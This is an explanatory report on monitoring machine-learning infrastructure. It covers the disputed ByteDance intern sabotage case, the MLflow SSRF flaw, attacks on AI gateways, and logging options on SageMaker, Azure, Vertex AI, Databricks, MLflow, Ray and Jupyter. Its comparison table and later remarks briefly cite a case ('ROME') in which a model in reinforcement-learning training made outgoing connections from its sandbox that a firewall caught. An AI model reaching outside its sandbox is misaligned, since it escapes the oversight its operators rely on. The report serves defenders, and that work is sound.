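ByteDance dismissed a research intern in August 2024. According to TechNode, the company alleged that the intern tampered with code during a model training project in June and July because the intern was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. The company sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. It said the interference affected a research project in its commercialization technology team but no official projects. According to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*, the company said rumors that put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated.

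The court of first instance awarded 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the claim. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, reports that the court treated the matter as a breach of contract, not a crime. According to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), ByteDance appealed and the appeal was still pending in October 2026, so the ruling was not final.

Three accounts differ on how long the sabotage lasted. ByteDance's internal notice covers June and July. In a podcast released in October 2026, the intern admitted to interfering about five times over about ten days. The intern said that a newer intern had been stopping other people's jobs and managers had done nothing, so the intern retaliated by using a program written by GPT to stop or stall the newer intern's jobs. The intern rejects the word "poisoning". Former colleagues, five of whom gave their names, then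 published a statement that dates the sabotage from March to the end of July. 凤凰网 looked up three of the witnesses online and found backgrounds that fit, including work on one of the affected projects, which supports their identities but not their allegations. As of mid-October, the intern hadn't responded to the statement.

The colleagues' version is the most informative about monitoring, if it is true. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义* (2026) summarizes their allegations about two projects and stresses that they are one side's account. The first project, an image generator called LlamaGen, kept having training problems until its lead downloaded a fresh copy of the language model weights it relied on. A later check allegedly found that someone had altered the copy in the team's shared folder. In the second, a video generator called Goku, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) would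 suddenly jump or a job would quit, and the same code worked sometimes and failed at other times. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause until a breakthrough on July 30.

The colleagues had reasons to suspect the hardware. According to *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the statement alleges that the logged training values looked normal even though someone had changed how the model was learning, and that the faults never recurred when the team tried to reproduce them. The colleagues say they later found the files responsible in the intern's personal directory.

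The researchers, not a security team, noticed the trouble because training went wrong, so the first sign came from the platform's metrics. But large training jobs also fail because of bad memory chips, network faults and ordinary bugs, and a chart of the loss looks much the same whatever the cause. A more basic weakness is that the training job calculates these metrics itself, so anyone who can change the job's code may be able to change what it reports.

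If the colleagues' version is true, regularly comparing the shared weights with the published originals would have exposed the alteration at the next check. Downloading a fresh copy served as the same test, though nobody realized it at the time. Identifying the person would also have required a record of which user account changed the shared files. If the intern's version is true, the team would have needed a log of who stopped which job. Either log would have to be kept on a system that team members couldn't edit, because the colleagues allege that the scripts used administrator rights and restored the dates on altered files.

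A log of this kind would also have protected anyone wrongly suspected. A ByteDance insider quoted in 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) said the intern had repeatedly blamed another intern while the company and the university were handling the case. When several people have the same access and no log shows who did what, an innocent colleague cannot easily rebut such a claim.

### The MLflow flaw of August 2026

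In August 2026, attackers targeted a flaw in MLflow, the experiment tracker and model registry. The flaw, CVE-2026-64849, let an outsider make an MLflow server send requests to addresses that only the server could reach.

One such address belongs to the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a machine the credentials for its own role. The MLflow server would pass those credentials back to the outsider, who could then act in the cloud as that server. If the bank's server is allowed to read the storage area that holds the weights files, the outsider could read them too. Mueller, an engineer at the security company ArmorCode, described a similar worst case in Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026), in which the outsider moves on to other storage, workloads and cloud management tools.

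Cyber Daily dates the flaw's disclosure to August 2. MITRE's entry in the public CVE catalogue, *MLflow* (2026), followed on August 17 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. watchTowr, a company that sells monitoring of internet-facing systems, says attacks began within hours of the CVE assignment. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 19 and gave federal agencies two weeks to install the fix, version 3.15.0. A security team that waited for the CVE number before reacting would have lost 15 days and, by watchTowr's account, had only hours left before attacks began.

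SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* describes attackers stealing credentials and secrets. The evidence that watchTowr's Ganchev gave Cyber Daily is narrower and comes from honeypots, which are good for showing when attackers start and what they try, but can't show how many real companies lost anything. None of these accounts names a company that did. MITRE's entry includes CISA's assessment that exploitation was "active", without giving the basis for it.

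The number of vulnerable servers is also unclear. SecurityWeek quotes watchTowr as saying that every MLflow version before 3.15.0 is affected. Rapid7 later narrowed this to versions from 3.3.0 onward and added that an outsider without credentials can use the flaw only if the server's login function is off, as it is by default. MLflow has more than 60 million downloads a month, but Mueller warned against estimating exposure from downloads. Companies may not know how many MLflow servers they have, because research and development teams also run them and asset inventories can miss them.

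watchTowr's advice to companies was to install the fix and review their audit logs. On a server without a login, such a review may not get far. The request that stole the credentials has no user attached to it, and an administrator who never turned on request logging has no entry at all. The theft is an exchange between the server and the metadata service, which a cloud audit log normally doesn't cover. What the audit log can show is the next step, when the MLflow server's role appears from an address that doesn't belong to the server. To find the theft itself, the bank would need a log of requests to the MLflow server and another of the requests the server sent out.

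### Attacks on AI gateways

Many companies also use language models that other companies run. They often route requests through a gateway, a service that stores the API keys for the model providers and limits which models each application can use. Someone who controls the gateway can take the keys and run up charges on them.

Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at one such gateway, LiteLLM, and at two related products. RAGFlow lets a language model search a company's documents, and Kestra runs automated sequences of tasks. The account doesn't name victims or give dates. It lists the alerts that Microsoft's security product, Defender, can raise for each step, so it also promotes the product. Microsoft is still unusually frank about what it couldn't establish.

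In the LiteLLM incident, the best evidence was a record of which program started which. A gateway passes messages along and normally has no reason to open a command shell, but this one opened a shell and started Python programs that collected keys from its settings and database. The intruders also prepared the machine for mining and arranged a way to return. Even an analyst who had never heard of LiteLLM could have seen from the process records alone that something was wrong.

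In the RAGFlow incident, the server first fetched a web address supplied by an outsider, which produced an unusual outgoing connection but no new process. Several days later, the intruders were running code on the server. They changed RAGFlow's startup files so that it would copy any model provider's key that staff entered from then on. Microsoft is highly confident that they got in through the exposed application, but has low confidence about which flaw they used. The vulnerable parts of RAGFlow all run inside one process, so software that watches processes from outside couldn't tell them apart. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software has the same difficulty with the cells of a notebook.

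The Kestra intruders used the product's normal ability to run tasks to open shells and start a miner. They also read settings belonging to other containers on the machine. Later they saved some of what they collected in Kestra's own data store. This left fewer separate files, so an investigator who examined only the machine's disk could have missed part of the theft.

For RAGFlow, the missing record was a log of requests inside the application, showing the function and account each one used, which might have identified the flaw. Acting on the first outgoing connection would have helped more, because it gave several days' warning and an ordinary network log can record it. The equivalent for Kestra is a log of who created each workflow and when. Microsoft thinks the intruders bypassed Kestra's login, so the log might have had the wrong name or none, but the workflow and its creation time would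 still have been useful.

Attempts like these seem to be common. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that Wiz, another security company, ran honeypots for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and various other AI services. As with MLflow, these attacks were on decoys, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers compromise real gateways.

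### Comparing the cases

| Case | How long it ran | What recorded it | Who noticed | Record that could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Unpublished; recurred over several training runs | Cloud firewall and reinforcement learning traces | The training team, after a firewall alert | Outgoing connections labeled by episode |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | Possibly from September 2024 to at least November 2025 | Ray's job history | Oligo, an outside company | Job submissions in the SIEM, with the sender's address |
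| ByteDance (disputed) | Ten days, two months or nearly five months, depending on who is asked | Training logs, which showed only symptoms | Researchers whose jobs were failing | Changes to shared files and stopped jobs, by account |
| MLflow flaw | Attacks began within hours of August 17, 2026; no durations for real victims | Honeypots | watchTowr, an outside company | Requests to and from the MLflow server |
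| AI gateways | Unpublished; several days from first probe to code execution at RAGFlow | Process and network records | Microsoft | Requests and workflows inside the application, by account |

Conventional security tools did better in these cases than the earlier complaints about them might suggest. A firewall caught ROME's traffic, and process records showed the shells at LiteLLM and Kestra. These tools detected activity that would look wrong on any server, such as cryptocurrency mining, strange outgoing connections and a web service suddenly opening a shell. A company that has none of these tools on its training machines should probably add them before buying anything designed for machine learning.

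The ROME team could explain the effects it saw because it had traces of what the model did inside each episode. Microsoft had good process records at RAGFlow but nothing comparable from inside the application, and the cause is still uncertain. Neither kind of record would have been enough alone. Without the firewall, the ROME team might never have looked at the traces, even though they contained the evidence.

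Platform metrics need to be checked against a second source. Ray's chart showed an idle GPU whose memory was in use, and ByteDance's researchers allegedly spent months with logs that looked normal. In both cases, the chart or log depended on software that an intruder or insider could influence or work around. Measurements taken outside that software, such as GPU use by process or a comparison of files with their originals, are more trustworthy. The metrics are still worth watching, since failing training jobs first alerted the ByteDance researchers.

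The five cases are not a representative sample of incidents. Mining turns up at ROME, in ShadowRay and at two of Microsoft's three products, and it is easy to notice because it uses processors for days and keeps contacting outside machines. Security companies have good reason to publish attacks that their products detect, but companies that discover something quieter have little reason to publish it. An unknown number of incidents are missing because nobody noticed them. If someone used the bank's shared role to download the fraud model's weights once, the theft would add one entry to that day's 300,000 or more data events, assuming the bank recorded data events at all.

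## Finding the machine learning systems that need watching

The first task is to make an inventory of machine learning systems, because a security team can't collect logs from a server it doesn't know about. When the MLflow flaw became public in August 2026, a company with no list of its MLflow servers couldn't be sure it had updated them all.

Hawkins and Thompson relay advice that Azure Machine Learning users list their models, workspaces, pipelines, endpoints and datasets, along with any outside suppliers these depend on. A company with several platforms should add its notebooks, training clusters, experiment trackers, registries and artifact stores. The inventory should also include the identities that can access these assets. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) counts passwords, tokens and other access keys as machine learning assets alongside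 datasets and models, which makes sense because someone who steals the right key can get in without breaking through other defenses. For each entry, the company should record an owner, a location, the role it runs under and the date somebody last confirmed the details.

### Where to look

Cloud providers can list the notebooks, training jobs, endpoints and roles in a customer's account, so most companies should start there. Cisco's *AI BOM*, a scanning tool, can query cloud environments as well as code. But a listing covers only the accounts and regions that somebody thinks to query. It may show a rented machine but not the MLflow server that a data scientist installed on it. It also leaves out systems in a company's own data center.

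A network scan, which tries each address in a range and checks for a response, can find some of those systems. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found 320,102 public language model services this way, across 15 software frameworks, and Oligo's count of exposed Ray servers was also in the hundreds of thousands. These counts include only systems that outsiders can reach. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, accepts connections only from the same machine unless someone changes a setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 Ollama hosts where someone had apparently changed it. No network scan, even from inside the company, can find the many installations that keep the default setting, but EDR on a laptop could still detect the program running.

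A company that scans once a year will probably miss short-lived servers. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and its partner Censys saw 36% of the hosts exactly once, though some of these may be home connections whose address changed. The researchers couldn't classify 16% to 19% of the hosts by type of network, depending on the method. The bank has an easier job because it is scanning its own addresses, but it still has to find out who runs each server.

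Billing records help find these systems, because every charge belongs to an account and somebody has to approve the budget. A bill for GPUs can reveal a training cluster that a team built outside the official platform, and an expense claim can reveal one that an employee rented with a company card. But models that work on tables, such as the bank's fraud model, often train well on ordinary processors, so the bank's most important model could easily be missing from the GPU bill. GPUs the bank bought outright don't show up there either.

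Traffic to public model hubs shows who is bringing models in from outside, but it is a weak signal by itself because so many people do it. Netskope, which sells network security, found downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face at 67% of organizations in 2025, according to Electronics Media's *Netskope Threat Labs*. It also found Ollama at 33% of organizations that year, and IT Brief UK, using Netskope's customer data, puts Ollama at 41% for 2026. A model download by a production server deserves more attention than one by a data scientist's laptop. Traffic logs won't reveal a model that someone trained from scratch on the bank's own data or copied from a colleague.

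Scanning code repositories covers part of that gap. Cisco's tool reads the code, identifies the libraries it calls and looks them up in a catalogue of AI components, so it can miss a library that the bank wrote itself. It supports Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Go, Rust, Ruby and C#, but not C++ or R. In TechRadar's *Protectors of the modern world*, Dyment, a vice president at JFrog, names C++ and R, along with Python, as typical languages for building models. A repository scan also can't find a notebook that nobody saved to a repository, and it may flag code that nobody has run for years.

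The remaining method is to ask people, which is the only reliable way to learn what a model is for and whether anyone acts on its output. Interviewing the bank's 60 data scientists for 20 minutes each would take 20 hours. However, people forget old systems, and some will not mention a system they expect to lose.

The overlap between two methods gives a rough estimate of how many systems both have missed. Suppose the cloud listing finds 50 systems and the interviews find 40, with 32 on both lists, for a total of 58 different systems. The listing found 32 of the 40 systems from the interviews, or 80%. If it found 80% of all systems, there are 50 divided by 0.8, or about 62, and roughly four are still missing. This assumes that the two methods are independent. In practice, both tend to find the well-known systems, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

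### Models that nobody approved

Employees sometimes build or run models without permission, a practice that security vendors call "shadow AI" or "shadow ML". Surveys suggest that it is common and that executives underestimate it.

Security Boulevard's *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (2026) covers a survey of more than 650 senior cybersecurity leaders in North America and Europe. ArmorCode was a partner in the survey. Ninety percent of enterprises said they had visibility into their AI, but 59% confirmed or suspected shadow AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 49% gave both answers. Both can be true, since a company with good visibility is more likely to find unapproved systems.

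Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, surveyed 292 senior executives and a group of knowledge workers for *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). Ninety percent of the executives were confident in their visibility into AI tools, while 52% of employees admitted using such tools without approval, often through personal accounts. The Daily Star's *Most companies can't control their own AI, survey finds* reports a similar result from a Cybersecurity Insiders survey of 235 security and technology leaders in the United States and Britain. Three quarters of their organizations had discovered unapproved AI tools.

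All three surveys mainly cover AI tools and agents, and they count an employee who pastes text into a chatbot as a user of unapproved AI. They don't measure how many companies have unapproved training jobs or endpoints, which is what the bank needs to know. Okta and ArmorCode also sell products that are easier to sell when companies worry about unapproved AI. The gap between executives and employees is still a good reason to interview the people who write the code instead of their managers.

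Suppose an analyst in the bank's lending team builds a model in a notebook that predicts which borrowers will fall behind, and emails the scores to colleagues every Monday. The model has no endpoint, registry entry or GPU bill to reveal it, but an interview or a scan of the notebook files might. The bank will probably hear about more such models if it first offers a period in which people can register them without punishment. The bank may still have to suspend this model until someone has checked it, because its scores could affect whether customers get loans.

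### A bill of materials for each model

A model's inventory entry should also list what went into the model. Software companies already keep software bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds information about the model, its data and its training. Two standard formats, CycloneDX and the Linux Foundation's SPDX, cover models. CycloneDX version 1.7 became a formal standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025).

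CycloneDX's *ai models and model cards* uses a fictional text-to-speech model as an example. The model's record has fields for its publisher, version, the older model it is based on, training data, error rate and known limitations, such as poor results outside English. The model's entry links to a separate entry for the training data. The SPDX AI Working Group defines similar fields, including ones for training settings and energy use.

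For version 14 of the bank's fraud model, the record would identify the table of card payments, the code, the libraries and the weights file. It would also include a hash of the weights file, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if they change. If the bank later discovers 500 false labels in that table, it can search the records for every model trained on it. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI also expects such records to speed up the response to vulnerabilities and breaches (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

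In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for a machine learning system's bill of materials. The elements fall into seven categories: the record itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The working group considered adding a field for how much a system decides by itself, which would help in judging the damage from a break-in, but left it out. It also warned that a bill of materials does little for security unless a company connects it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

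The pipeline has to fill in these fields automatically, because nobody will do it by hand for 300 training jobs a day. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a training platform that does this for every job. A worker machine downloads the data, the starting model and the settings, trains the model in an isolated container, computes hashes of all the files and writes a signed CycloneDX record. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. At that rate, the bank's 300 jobs would need two extra minutes a day.

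The platform runs only a few approved kinds of training and no custom scripts, because a user who could run any code could also falsify the record. Few data scientists would accept this restriction for everyday work, though a bank might insist on it for a model's final training run before production. The platform also can't detect false labels in a well-formed dataset.

*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) takes a more permissive approach. Its tool collects the information from MLflow, GitHub, Hugging Face and the data science site Kaggle, without changing the training process. It copies settings and metrics directly and uses a language model to write the descriptive fields from the code and documentation. The researchers tested it on eight open-source projects and rated 59% of the 124 fields it produced as perfect and 32% as good. The copied settings and metrics were consistently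 perfect, but the language model sometimes invented details. It also had trouble describing the documented models' limitations, which were often missing from the project files.

The test covered only eight small projects, and the researchers had themselves added MLflow to the training scripts. At the bank, the tool would have little to copy from a job that never logged to MLflow, and anyone who can edit MLflow's data could change the record. The bank should label the fields that a language model wrote, so that an investigator doesn't treat a guess as evidence. It could also set the registry to reject any version without a complete record, which would not affect experiments.

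The bank has to define "complete" itself, because a valid record can be nearly empty. Beyond the basic format, the SPDX specification's AI profile requires only two statements about a model's license. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated 97,940 CycloneDX records for public models with more than 100 downloads. Every record had all the required fields, but only 38,542 (39%) named a dataset and only 211 had a meaningful description. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100 and the lowest was 47, so a middling score is little evidence that a record is complete. Some of the missing information may exist in a form that the generator couldn't read.

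Closed models leave even larger gaps. Suppose the bank summarizes customer complaints with a language model that another company runs. The bank has no weights file to hash, so under the G7 guidance it should enter the hash as unknown. It can't check the provider's description of the training data, and it may be unable to tell if the provider changes the model without changing its name. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) also found no clear place in SPDX 3.0 or CycloneDX 1.6 for evidence of who published a model. The bank can still record the provider, the model name and version it requests, the applications that use the model, the customer data they send and the account billed for it.

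### Ranking by consequence

A bank that has found a few hundred systems can't watch them all equally closely, especially when data events cost extra. Hawkins and Thompson list four reasons to attack a machine learning platform: to avoid the cost of developing a model, obtain sensitive data, extort the owner or disrupt a service. These reasons suggest asking whether each system makes live decisions, what data it learned from, what its theft would cost and what else its role can access.

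The table applies these questions to four assets at the bank.

| Rank | Asset | Live decisions | Data | Cost of theft | Reach of its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared execution role for notebooks | None directly | Can read card payments | Access to everything the role can reach | Can read and overwrite the weights of all 40 production models |
| 2 | MLflow server | Its aliases determine which versions go live | Settings and results of past runs | Exposes how the bank builds its models | Can read all stored weights |
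| 3 | Fraud model and its endpoint | Scores every card payment | Card payments | Criminals could test payments on a copy until one passes | Can read its own weights file |
| 4 | Forecast of cash machine demand | None; staff review it each morning | Daily withdrawal totals | Low | Can read one table |

An asset should rank at least as high as the most important thing it can change. The shared role therefore comes first, because anyone who controls it can steal or replace the fraud model and 39 others. The MLflow server comes second, because someone who controls it can move the "champion" alias of any model to an older or weaker version, but in this example can't overwrite the weights. The bank shouldn't simply give points for each column, because the fraud model does badly on three of the four questions and would probably come first.

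The ranking ignores how likely an attack is. If the MLflow server is open to the internet without a login, the bank should fix that today, whatever the server's rank. Ranks can also change quickly. If the bank starts using the cash forecast to order deliveries automatically, it has to rank the forecast again, because the forecast now determines live decisions.

### Noticing when the inventory is out of date

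The inventory starts to go out of date as soon as the bank finishes it, because data scientists start new notebooks, teams replace endpoints and owners change jobs. A yearly review is too infrequent for systems that may last only a few days, so the bank needs an automatic check, preferably every day.

One good check is to count the endpoints that have no registry entry. Suppose the cloud listing shows 46 endpoints, the registry has 40 production models, and only 38 names appear in both. Eight endpoints then have no registry entry, and two registered models have no endpoint. The eight could be tests that somebody forgot to shut down, or models that skipped approval. The two might be retired models, or they might run somewhere the listing doesn't cover. Comparing only the totals would show a difference of six, and it would show no difference if the totals were equal, even if several names didn't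 match.

The bank can also match the owners in the inventory against the current staff list, the accounts on the GPU bill against the known training clusters, and the roles in the cloud account against the roles in the inventory. A rising number of mismatches means that people are building systems faster than they register them, or that registration is too much trouble.

Counting endpoints misses the lending analyst's Monday scores, or a model that runs overnight and writes its results to a table. To catch these, the bank can look for any identity that reads customer data or a weights file but has no entry in the inventory. This works only if the bank records data events for the storage areas involved.

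## Turning on the logs of each platform

Azure and Google, like AWS, record management events by default and leave most data events for the customer to turn on. The details differ between products and change over time, so a security team should read the current documentation for each platform in its inventory, turn on the logs it needs and confirm that the expected entries arrive.

### Amazon SageMaker

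CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, is active from the day a customer opens an account. According to AWS's guide to SageMaker logging, it records all of SageMaker's management events by default, such as the creation of a training job or an endpoint. Each entry includes the account or role that made the request, the time of the request and the IP address it came from. Customers can search the past 90 days of these events for free, one region at a time. To keep events longer, they have to create a trail, a setting that copies events to their own storage. AWS recommends a trail that covers every region. If the bank's trail covered only the region the bank normally uses, it would miss a training cluster that an intruder started in another region.

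CloudTrail treats requests to an endpoint as data events, which it logs only if the customer selects them. The entries record who called the fraud endpoint and when, but omit the request parameters. This keeps card payment data out of the log, but it also limits an investigator who suspects that someone is copying the model by sending it thousands of test payments. The investigator could see that one account made far more requests than usual, but not what those requests contained.

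AWS's *Logging and monitoring*, an older guide, lists endpoint calls as an exception that CloudTrail doesn't log, so a team that relied on it would have no reason to look for the option to log them. SageMaker's standard metrics can't replace those logs because they don't identify the caller. AWS counts requests every minute by endpoint and model variant, and keeps the counts for 15 months.

SageMaker also has optional data events for training jobs in which a model learns by attempting tasks, as ROME did. AWS hides the model's inputs and outputs in these entries but includes an identifier for each attempt. The entries cover only requests to the training service, so they wouldn't show a connection from the sandbox to an outside machine.

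Automatic tuning can make a count of training jobs too low. When a data scientist asks SageMaker to search for the best settings, SageMaker starts a series of jobs, and CloudTrail logs them as service events instead of customer requests. A query for customer requests alone will return the one tuning request and miss the training jobs that followed.

The weights file sits in S3, so logging access to it is a separate decision. If the bank turned on every SageMaker logging option but none for S3, it would have no record of someone downloading the file directly from storage.

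AWS also offers MLflow as a hosted service. Since August 2026, customers have been able to encrypt its data with their own keys. According to AWS's *SageMaker MLflow now supports customer managed keys* (2026), they can now also trace all access to the data through CloudTrail. A log of key use would show that a role decrypted some data, but possibly not which run or model the data belonged to.

### Azure Machine Learning

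Azure Machine Learning generates detailed logs but doesn't keep them by default. According to Microsoft, the customer first has to create a diagnostic setting that selects which categories of log to keep and where to send them. The customer can't recover entries from before the setting was created. Only the activity log is collected from the start. It records operations performed on a resource from outside, such as creating a workspace or starting a virtual machine.

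Microsoft lists 26 log categories for a workspace, the area where a team keeps its machine learning work. They include access to models, data sets, notebook machines and experiment runs, and several have separate versions for reading and changing. One covers changes to data labels. If the bank's staff labeled payments in Azure's own labeling tool, this category should show someone relabeling 500 of them, but presumably not the same edit made directly in a database table.

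Azure's registries, which share models between workspaces, have their own log categories, one for reads and one for writes. Each entry includes the user's identity and the asset's name and version. An analyst at the bank could see that a particular data scientist opened version 14 of the fraud model, which is much easier to interpret than an S3 entry showing that a shared role read a file with a long name. The registry needs its own diagnostic setting, so a team that configured only its workspaces would miss these entries.

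The storage beneath the registry or workspace also needs logging, because someone with the right access can replace a model file there. To detect a swapped model in Azure, Hawkins had to combine the storage service's log of file reads and writes with Azure Machine Learning's log of access to models and data stores.

Microsoft also recommends three alerts for the service, covering failed deployments, unusable machines and quota use above 90%. All three are meant for operations staff and provide little security monitoring, though the quota alert might catch an intruder who rents a lot of machines for mining.

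The monitoring guide and the list of workspace categories come from Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China. A company using Azure elsewhere should compare them with the options in its own account.

### Google Vertex AI

Google now calls Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* describes an Admin Activity log that customers can't turn off. The log records creating training jobs, deploying a model to an endpoint, changing the aliases of model versions and exporting a model. If the bank kept its fraud model on this platform, the log would show someone moving the "champion" alias or exporting a copy of the model.

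A second group, called Data Access logs, is off by default. It covers predictions and read requests, such as listing the models in a project or viewing the details of one. An intruder who browses the registry for a model worth stealing would therefore leave no trace in the default log until the export. BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, is an exception because its Data Access logs are always on. If the bank kept its card payments in BigQuery, the bank would have a record of who read them without changing any setting.

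The categories don't always match what their names suggest. Google lists the deletion of a search index among the optional *read* operations, so the default log doesn't contain every deletion.

A missing permission can also make a log look empty. Google's standard role for viewing logs doesn't cover the Data Access entries in the default storage area, which require the Private Logs Viewer role. An analyst without that role could search for predictions, find none and wrongly conclude that nobody had turned the log on or, worse, that nobody had used the endpoint.

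No single Google log records both the caller and the content of a request. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, the Data Access log records the caller's account and address but no content, while request-response logging saves the full request and answer for a sample of requests, without the caller. An investigator trying to find out who sent a suspicious payment to the fraud model would have to match entries from the two logs, and the payment might not be in the sample.

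### Databricks

Databricks includes a hosted version of MLflow, and its audit log covers that tracker in detail. Databricks' *Audit log reference* lists actions such as reading or writing an artifact, with its experiment and run, and creating a model version, with its source run and location. The log also records when a user changes which models an endpoint serves and how it divides traffic between them. When someone requests the address for downloading a model version, the log shows that they received the address, not that they completed the download.

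Databricks doesn't log the code that people run in notebooks unless an administrator turns on an option called verbose audit logs. Its documentation page *Enable verbose audit logs* explains that the platform then records the text of each cell, whether a person or a scheduled job ran it. Jupyter itself doesn't keep this record. The Databricks log leaves out the results, so an analyst could see a command that prints a customer table but not which customers appeared. Turning the option on or off is also logged, which is useful because an intruder with administrator rights might turn it off first.

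On Azure, the audit log requires Databricks' Premium plan. According to Microsoft's *Diagnostic log reference*, Azure's diagnostic settings omit some events, including all account-level events. A team that exports the logs through these settings therefore gets fewer events than one that queries the table inside Databricks.

### Self-hosted MLflow, Ray and Jupyter

A company that runs open-source software on its own machines has to set up most of the logging itself. MLflow, for example, appears to have no audit log, meaning a record of who did what to which model. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* doesn't list one among the features of version 3.18.0, from November 2026. An earlier release could have added one, but Hawkins's 2025 guidance on detecting misuse of MLflow relied on the access log of the web server that MLflow runs on.

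Even that log requires an administrator to start the server with extra options. Those options were for a web server called gunicorn, so a team should check that its version of MLflow still uses it. An access log typically shows the address a request came from, the time, the path requested and whether the request succeeded. Hawkins could use the path to recognize someone searching for model versions or downloading an artifact. But the details of a change are usually in the body of the request, which the access log doesn't keep. The log might show that somebody set an alias, but not that the alias "champion" moved from version 14 back to version 9.

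The log also can't identify a user unless an administrator has turned on MLflow's login function. The role-based permissions introduced in version 3.13.0 require the login too. MLflow takes the user name on each run from the data scientist's own machine, so the name is good enough for colleagues to tell whose run it is but is poor evidence in an investigation.

MLflow 3.18.0 added a mode in which the server handles files only through presigned links. A presigned link is a temporary web address that lets its holder transfer one file directly to or from storage. This reduces the server's load, but a bank that uses this mode needs two logs to trace a download. MLflow's log would show the request for the link, and the storage log would show the download, probably under the MLflow server's role.

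Ray's job history can't show who submitted a job unless something outside Ray requires a login. The bank should put a server in front of Ray that makes users log in and records each submission. It should also copy the job history elsewhere, because it may disappear when the team shuts down the cluster.

JupyterHub's event log covers server activity but not the code that runs in the kernel. A bank that needs a record of that code would have to add a tool to the kernel or move its sensitive work to a platform that logs notebook cells.

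| Platform | On by default | Customer must turn on | Still missing | Document and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker | Management events, for 90 days | Endpoint calls, S3 file access, longer storage | Content of endpoint requests | AWS, undated, with examples from July 2026 |
| Azure Machine Learning | Activity log | All resource logs, including registry reads and writes | File access in storage, which has its own log | Microsoft, undated |
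| Vertex AI | Admin Activity log | Data Access logs, request-response logging | Caller and content in one log | Google Cloud, undated, uses the new product name |
| Databricks, with hosted MLflow | Audit log, including artifacts and registry | Text of notebook commands | Results of commands | Databricks, undated |
| Self-hosted MLflow | No audit log found | Login, web-server access log | Details of most changes | Hawkins, 2025; Releasebot, November 2026 |
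| Ray | Job history | A login and log in front of the cluster | Who submitted a job, if there is no login | Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025 |
| Jupyter | Performance and usability logs | JupyterHub's event log | Code run in the kernel | NCSA paper, 2024; JupyterHub, undated |

Most of the cloud documents are undated, so they are hard to use as evidence that a setting was available or a default applied at a particular time. A bank that may have to explain its logging to a regulator should save a dated copy of each page it relies on.

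### Finding the person behind a shared role

When the bank's shared execution role reads the fraud model's weights at 3:10 a.m., the log entry doesn't identify a person. It may not identify the machine either. According to AWS, when several notebook machines use one role, CloudTrail doesn't show by default which of them acted.

The simplest fix is to give each data scientist a separate role. The bank would have to maintain 60 roles instead of one, but it could limit each role to the data that person needs, which would reduce the damage from a stolen credential. Where separate roles are impractical, AWS has two ways to record the person's identity in log entries made under a shared role.

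The older one, source identity, is a label that AWS attaches to a session when someone assumes a role, and it stays with the session even if another role is assumed later. In SageMaker Studio Classic, AWS's older notebook environment, the label is the name of the user's profile. AWS's *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity* explains that training jobs inherit the label. If a data scientist starts a job in the afternoon and the job reads a file at 3:10 a.m., the log entry for that read contains both the role and the data scientist's profile name.

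Source identity is off by default. According to AWS's *Turn on sourceIdentity in CloudTrail logs for SageMaker AI Studio Classic*, an administrator turns it on for a whole domain (a group of users with common settings), and all applications in the domain have to be stopped first. The roles involved also need a permission that allows source identity. Without it, attempts to create jobs fail, so a careless rollout at the bank could stop the nightly retraining of production models. It would be sensible to try the change on a small test domain first. AWS also tells administrators to prevent users from modifying the domain, presumably because they could then turn source identity off.

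The label is missing from the logs in shared spaces, where several people work in one environment. It may also be missing in the newer version of Studio. A developer reported in *using sourceIdentity in new Sagemaker studio instead of Sagemaker classic*, a question on an AWS forum, that the label worked in Studio Classic but no longer appeared in the logs after a move to the newer Studio. That is a single report, but a team that has migrated should check its own logs for the label.

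The newer Studio has trusted identity propagation, which AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Studio now supports trusted identity propagation* announced in August 2025. It requires staff to sign in through AWS's central login service, IAM Identity Center. According to AWS's *Trusted identity propagation architecture and compatibility*, SageMaker takes the user's identity from the login service, creates a role session that carries this identity, and passes the session to other services when the user opens data or starts work. Those services can then record the identity in their logs and use it to decide what the user can access. Two data scientists with the same role could therefore have different rights to the card payment table, which source identity alone doesn't provide.

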